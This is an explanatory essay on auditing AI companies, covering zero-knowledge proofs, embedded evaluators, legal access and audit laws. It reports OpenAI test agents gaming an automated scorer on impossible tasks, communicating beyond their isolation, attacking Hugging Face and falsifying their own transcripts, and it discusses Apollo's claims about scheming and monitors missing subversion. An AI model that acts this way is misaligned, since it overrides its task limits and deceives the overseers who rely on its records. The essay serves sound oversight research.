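A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about secret information without revealing anything else about that information. An honest company can always convince the auditor of a true statement, while a company without information that makes the statement true has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents an audit built on such proofs. The company publishes commitments to its training data and weights, along with a proof that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. An auditor can then ask, for example, whether a copyrighted work is in the data. The company calculates the answer and proves that it is correct for the committed data. The auditor learns the answer and the model's architecture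 but doesn't see the data or the weights.

The team demonstrated this for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. Proofs are much harder to produce for larger models, because the company has to prove far more calculations. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called Kaizen as an attempt to make proofs of training more practical. Kaizen's developers reported that proving one training step took about 15 minutes for a network with 10 million parameters, although checking the proof took less than a second. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months, and leading language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

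Proving a single answer is more realistic. In 2024 the developers of another system, zkLLM, reported generating each proof for a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. That could be fast enough for an auditor checking a few hundred answers, but not for a chatbot that has to reply in seconds. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) therefore recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, and checking a sample or relying on secure hardware for services that handle a constant stream of requests.

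Faster proofs would still not show that the data a company committed to describe events accurately. A lender that recorded false reasons for past rejections could correctly prove that it had trained its model on those records. Similarly, an AI agent may falsify the log of its own work before anyone commits to it.

Fairness certificates have this weakness too. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that these certificates prove that a model has a property on a given test dataset. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, but commits to a selected sample in which the rates are 50% and 48%. It could then produce a valid proof that the gap is 2 percentage points. To prevent this, the auditor can choose the test cases at random after the company has committed to the model. To check whether past records are true and complete, the auditor has to compare them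 with evidence the company does not control, such as court files or the rejected applicants' own letters.

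## Auditors working inside AI companies

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside an AI company, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. They can see things that no outside test would reveal, but they depend on the company, which decides whom to admit, collects much of the data they examine and often reviews their report before publication. The assessment is adversarial only if the evaluators can still find and publish evidence that contradicts the company's account.

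*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such assessment of a leading developer to March 2026. One staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR's next assessment, at OpenAI that summer, shows in more detail what an embedded auditor can and cannot find out.

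### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that run programs and work through a task in many steps, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The company had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them began communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

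OpenAI let three people investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

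The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use or only being tested?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the exercises themselves contribute to the misbehaviour?

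OpenAI added the last question and limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to one of the internal systems involved, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators had no mandate to check whether the June event was the first.

These limits excluded a good deal. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists warnings that OpenAI missed. One team saw an agent using a message board in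 late May, another found related activity on 27 June, and an outage on the board set off a security incident on 5 July. An inquiry into these warnings would have examined the company's conduct, but most of the agreed questions were about what its agents did.

The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data. They also could not query the unreleased internal model that had powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the model under different conditions, for example to see whether it would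 still have cheated on a task it could solve.

Many agents could not solve their tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be hacked in the way the exercise requires. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

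### Checking records that agents had altered

The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the belief led many agents to look for ways to falsify the record. Some made a transcript show one command when the computer had run another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false entries of this kind, so the investigators had to test their main evidence before relying on it.

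- **Missing transcripts.** The investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 cannot support a much stronger claim. Even if they had traced every message, they could have been 95% confident only that the share was above about 97%.
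- **Gaps within transcripts.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. After allowing for this, the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.
- **Deleted messages.** They found agents trying to edit or delete messages but none that succeeded. They could not rule it out, because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained enough control to alter it.
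- **False entries.** An AI search for falsified commands found the 96 transcripts but missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. Every false entry the investigators saw was a small and obvious test. They reasoned that if agents had progressed to undetectable forgeries, some intermediate attempts would probably have shown up.
- **Timing.** The transcripts did not record when each action took place. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

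Nearly all of this evidence came from OpenAI. Tracing messages to transcripts would reveal a missing transcript, but not an omission that affected both sets of records. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. They had one useful outside source, a timeline published by Hugging Face. It listed 13 July as the date Hugging Face cut off the attackers, which matched the transcripts.

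### Using a suspect to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, of which the investigators could check only parts.

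The checks found serious errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents on the board had approved it.

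METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident that it would have noticed if it had. It says that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. Greenblatt, half in jest, called the result a "slop-vestigation". One possible safeguard is to have an open-weight model from another developer read a sample of the same transcripts on OpenAI's computers. The two models might share some weaknesses, but the second would not have been involved in the incident.

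### How more data changed the findings

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added an overlapping set of 1,196, which it chose with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding of what had happened and what the agents were trying to achieve "shifted greatly" on that last visit.

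The way OpenAI selected the first set may partly explain the change. A search for signs of intrusion favours agents that took part in the attack, and reveals less about what the others were doing or how the attack began. The fuller data also showed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators had earlier taken it for a stage of some joint project.

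OpenAI provided the additional transcripts after the investigators described the gaps in a draft of their report. This is good evidence that auditors working inside a cooperative company can get more material by pressing for it. But if the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, the published report would have drawn on less than a quarter of the transcripts the investigators eventually saw, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known how much the rest would change it.

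### What OpenAI could remove from the report

The agreement allowed the investigators to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. The private version had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. METR's report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can therefore tell roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR on how much they matter.

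OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims. The admission shows that a host company can influence a report without removing any text, because the auditor hopes to be invited again.

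Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers and accept that there may have been legitimate reasons for the limits. They object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they saw. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent, but Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed with part of the criticism, writing that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer for such investigations.

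### The case for embedding evaluators

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model can do damage inside the company long before customers use it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

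Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research centre GovAI, make a similar case. A company could in principle build a replica of its internal systems for remote evaluators, but they would struggle to confirm that it was accurate, and the originals change constantly. While working at Anthropic, METR found a flaw in the monitoring system that it described as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Evaluators on site can also compare the company's documents with what staff do, and follow up on surprises more quickly.

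The company may benefit too, because evaluators who already know its systems and have signed the necessary agreements can start investigating an incident sooner. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its model development and caused great cost and delay to its research.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments at least cover how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intended. They want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do comparable work, and the company to give reasons whenever it refuses a request. Assessments should run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company would then have to publish its response, and evaluators could take serious unresolved problems to its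 board.

Companies worry about exposing trade secrets, but also about what evaluators might find. An evaluator could discover that a safeguard the company had publicly praised has failed, and a court could later order the evaluator to hand over the evidence. A US court ordered the bank Capital One, for example, to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, companies that accept them take on a risk that others avoid.

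Charnock and colleagues accept that companies will have to bear much of this risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to find such problems. But one remedy they mention is an exit clause that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the findings the public most needs to see. It would therefore largely defeat their own recommendation that evaluators keep editorial control.

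### Minimum conditions

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies publicly supported embedding outside evaluators. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), soon set out what would make the results credible. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, who led the *Gender Shades* audit of face recognition. They ask for five things:

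- **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control.
- **Several points of view.** Each company should admit more than one organisation and let evaluators report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions should be limited in time and should protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
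- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue if they reach unflattering conclusions.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and talk to relevant staff one to one. Data belonging to customers and other third parties can be an exception.

The Hugging Face investigation, which came before the letter, would have met only some of these conditions. METR published its terms and took no payment, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and the investigators depended on OpenAI to select and export the data.

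The letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and wider access for researchers. A company that admits four organisations still chooses which four, and others may notice things that those four miss.

### Trying to disprove specific safety claims

An evaluator who can look at anything in a large company may not know where to start, and a vague assignment makes it easy for the company to say later that a question was out of scope. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators build assessments around the developer's own safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. This applies the usual approach of an adversarial audit inside a company.

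Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In particular, it wants to know whether a model ever tries to subvert the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently:

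1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests, including attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

A single confirmed attempt would refute the third claim, and a training task that rewarded models for evading oversight would count strongly against the first. Proving the third claim is much harder, because even if evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempt, almost one in every 1,000 transcripts overall could still contain one.

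A company would therefore rely largely on automated monitoring to support the third claim, which makes it depend on the fourth. Suppose a model attempted subversion three times and the monitoring had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt:

chance that monitoring catches nothing = (1 − 0.50)³ ≈ 13%

A clean record may mean only that the monitoring missed problems, so evaluators need to measure how often it catches known examples of them before giving the record much weight.

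The wording of a claim can also matter. Apollo's list in October included the claim that subversive reasoning "would be detected". When Apollo and OpenAI announced their joint pilot in November, the corresponding claim was that such reasoning would be "detectable". The new claim could be true even if no reader or monitoring system ever saw the reasoning, as long as a careful reader would recognise it.

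### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. In November the company announced its first agreements, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on the evaluators' announcements and on OpenAI's, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding good results. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training.

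| Evaluator | Subject | People and time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own software | Model internals |
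| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; in a second assessment, monitoring | Two assessments, the second agreed only preliminarily | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

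METR can set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected, whereas Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessment written for the company's researchers does less to help outsiders judge whether the company's claims are true.

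Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

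Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the strongest argument for embedding evaluators is that outsiders cannot examine internal models. The committee will receive the full findings, so Transluce's work on those models could still lead OpenAI to make changes, but the public will not be able to judge whether changes are needed.

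Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against misunderstandings and casual remarks, but it also means that if an employee privately contradicts the company's official position, Apollo cannot report the contradiction unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds other proof. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

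So far, none of this amounts to the access Altman described. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but also concludes that the access falls short of the promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

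### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that an essential part of Apollo's agreement is the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Weeks later, in early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training".

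OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the claims Apollo was meant to test.

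The two statements may describe the same offer. Meinke was writing about the full scope of the assessment and Chen about initial access, so they may disagree mainly about whether more will follow. Each side can cite OpenAI's November announcement, which promised access to "selected" material for a first stage, leaving the selection to OpenAI, but referred to models and checkpoints in the plural. Talks were continuing on 5 December.

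Unless the offer expands, Apollo could test only a small part of what it set out to examine. It could use records from one part of one model's training to check whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether the rest of the training did, or whether any model had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using it.

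## Legal powers to inspect and legal risks for auditors

Evaluators who work inside a company see only what it agrees to show them. An auditor without an agreement can test only what the public can reach, and may break the company's rules by doing so. Seeing more without the company's consent requires a legal power to compel access, which regulators sometimes have but independent auditors rarely do.

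### What can happen to an uninvited auditor

Terms of service, the contract a user accepts when opening an account, often forbid scraping, false accounts and attempts to get around safeguards. An auditor who uses sock puppets or tests for jailbreaks may therefore breach them, and the company can then suspend the account or sue for breach of contract. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) also makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and a company can sue under it if it has lost at least $5,000.

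**Sandvig v. Barr (2020).** Christian Sandvig, who had adapted the audit study to internet platforms, sued the US government with other researchers in 2016 because they feared prosecution for such tests. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake employers and job seekers, which the websites' terms prohibited. A federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a public website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The judge wrote that the opposite reading risked "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". The judge therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protects such research. The ruling does not bind other courts, and website owners could still sue for breach of contract.

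**Van Buren v. United States (2021).** A Georgia police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. A person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. The court did not decide whether a contract can make part of a computer off limits or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can. An auditor who continues after a company withdraws permission in writing is therefore less safe than one who only ignores the general terms of use.

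After these rulings, auditors face a greater threat from contract claims than from prosecution. The data company hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 an appeals court found that this probably did not violate the CFAA. But later that year a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and through contractors who used false profiles. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. That policy covers only federal prosecutors, and the department can change it.

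A company can stop an audit without going to court. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to share the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive. The company said the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. No court ruled on the suspension, so it remains unclear whether suspended researchers could force a platform to restore their access.

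### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Suspension is an even bigger obstacle for auditors of chatbots and image generators, who often cannot run a test without an account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. A company that offers a legal safe harbour promises not to take legal action over good-faith, public-interest research if the researchers follow established practice for disclosing security vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour adds a promise not to close their accounts.

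Companies have a legitimate reason to be cautious, because a researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon may send the same prompts as someone who wants to make one. A wrongdoer can also claim to be a researcher. A university or another trusted body could vouch for researchers, and companies could explain each suspension and hear appeals.

The most important condition concerns who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. When the paper appeared, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision to their "sole discretion". A promise on those terms gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company. Vouching for researchers in advance can let a company identify their accounts and give them different answers from those other users get. An outside body could avoid this by keeping the list of researchers secret and confirming a name only after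 the company suspends that person's account.

Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. In *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and include legal safe harbours. The programmes would borrow from bug bounties, under which software companies pay outsiders for reporting security holes. They also propose a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. But more people may then learn of a working attack before every company has blocked it. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, note that 34 people wrote the proposal, including specialists in law, security and social science as well as machine learning.

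Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. In 2024 Anthropic began paying selected researchers for jailbreaks that defeat its safeguards across many dangerous subjects. A programme that pays only for jailbreaks does not protect someone who tests a hiring model for racial bias. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, but each company decides whether to adopt it.

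Researchers have also sought legal protection through an exemption from the US ban on bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works, so that they could test AI systems for bias and other harms. The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over their services, which an exemption would not change.

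### The EU's Digital Services Act

European law goes further by requiring large platforms to give some outsiders access. The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group in August 2026. The Commission classified it as a search engine because the DSA has no category for AI systems. The strictest duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation.

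The DSA has separate rules for audits, research and regulatory investigations.

| Route | Who examines the platform | What they can obtain | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit (Article 37) | An audit firm commissioned by the platform | Relevant data, premises and answers to questions | The platform, which has a duty to cooperate |
| Non-public data (Article 40(4)) | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | The data named in an approved request | The regulator in the country where the platform is based |
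| Public data (Article 40(12)) | Eligible researchers, including those at non-profits | Data that anyone can see on the platform | The platform, at the risk of a fine if it refuses |
| Investigation | The Commission, with experts it appoints | Documents, interviews, inspections and explanations of algorithms | The Commission |

**Yearly audits.** The audit firm checks whether the platform has met its duties under the DSA, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that the resulting documents do not address whether companies keep users safe. Some figures in the platforms' own risk reports are hard to interpret. For instance, TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear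 whether these were all the synthetic content on the platform. Without the total, an outsider cannot calculate what share TikTok missed.

An auditor hired by a platform can still find against it. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. After a negative finding, a platform must explain what it will change or why it will not. The auditor cannot force changes, but the Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

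**Researchers' access.** Detailed rules on access to non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, according to which no researcher had obtained data through these rules by mid-September 2026. Regulators had reviewed applications closely, often over several rounds, but had approved none.

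Some of the delay comes from the conditions applicants must meet. They must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, and show that they can protect the data and cannot get it elsewhere. They may study only systemic risks in the EU, and they need a separate application for each platform. The Irish regulator decides most applications because most of the large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

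Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of what they hold, but Bruns calls these highly superficial. The Act also does not define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by interpreting the word narrowly, as predefined sets of anonymous, aggregated figures. Researchers had asked for much more, including the results of experiments platforms run on their own users, which could show whether a company knew that a change was harmful.

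Even an approved request would not let an auditor surprise the platform, because the platform learns which data the researcher wants and why, and then supplies the data itself. Researchers will still need to scrape the platform or recruit volunteers to check the data against what users see.

Enforcement has been stronger on access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers. The Commission objected that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. In October 2025 it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made public data too hard to obtain. The decision against X means that a platform can break EU law by enforcing a blanket ban on scraping, whereas the US rulings only limit when breaching such a ban is a crime. However, the decision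 protects only researchers who qualify under Article 40(12), and only when they study systemic risks in the EU.

The European Commission can demand information, interview people, inspect a platform's premises and order it to explain its algorithms. It can fine a company up to 1% of annual turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which gives companies a reason not to mislead it that they don't have with an ordinary auditor. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to preserve internal documents about future changes to its recommendation system, which no independent auditor could have done, and asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs.

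### Evaluations under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives the Commission similar powers over general-purpose models, whether or not they belong to a large platform. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the documents the developer has supplied are not enough to tell. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

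The AI Office can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. Under Article 92, the Commission can request access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording may be broad enough to include the model's weights, which the article does not mention, but a company could dispute this. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

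The Act allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access. This could help evaluators choose better tests, but it also gives the developer time to prepare. Because only the Commission holds these powers, a university or newsroom that suspects a fault can pass on its evidence but cannot demand an evaluation, and it can take part in one only if the AI Office appoints it.

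### US state laws on frontier audits

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for such companies, but those laws did not require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028.

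The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly outside audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, meaning risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the framework and met the law's related publication duties.

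The auditor is therefore testing the developer's conduct against rules the developer largely wrote. The framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally. But the developer decides which dangers would stop a release, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass the audit. The audit also does not cover discrimination or most other everyday harms.

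The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. An auditor who wants to query an unreleased model would have to argue that it counts as necessary material. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. It publishes the report with redactions to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and describes the reason for each. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive redacted copies, so they may be unable to check whether the redactions were justified.

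The maximum penalty for failing to commission an audit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the DSA's 6% limit would allow a fine of $30 million. Only the attorney general can sue to collect these penalties. The law protects employees who report dangers but has no safe harbour for outsiders who test a model uninvited.

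California has instead regulated the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires developers to undergo audits. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls this framework voluntary. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives developers one incentive to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that it was audited to the state's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

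The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars unregistered auditors only from conducting a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A newsroom that queries a chatbot and publishes the answers is not assessing such controls, so it should not need to register. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the ban as covering any AI audit by an unregistered auditor, which would outlaw most adversarial audits. The law also requires registered auditors to report material gaps in the evidence and access they had, which would help readers judge a favourable result.

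More states may follow. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors. MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and both California bills, though they prefer federal rules. The trade group BSA objected that California was acting before national and international standards were ready. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits nationally and override many state requirements, but it had not advanced by September 2026.

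### Local Law 144 as a test of mandatory audits

The Illinois audits have not started, but New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

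The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each race and sex, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate/selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.50, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law imposes no obligations when an audit finds a disparity. The employer can publish the ratio and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws. Cen and Alur add that the city's rules leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, so two auditors could follow the rules and measure different things.

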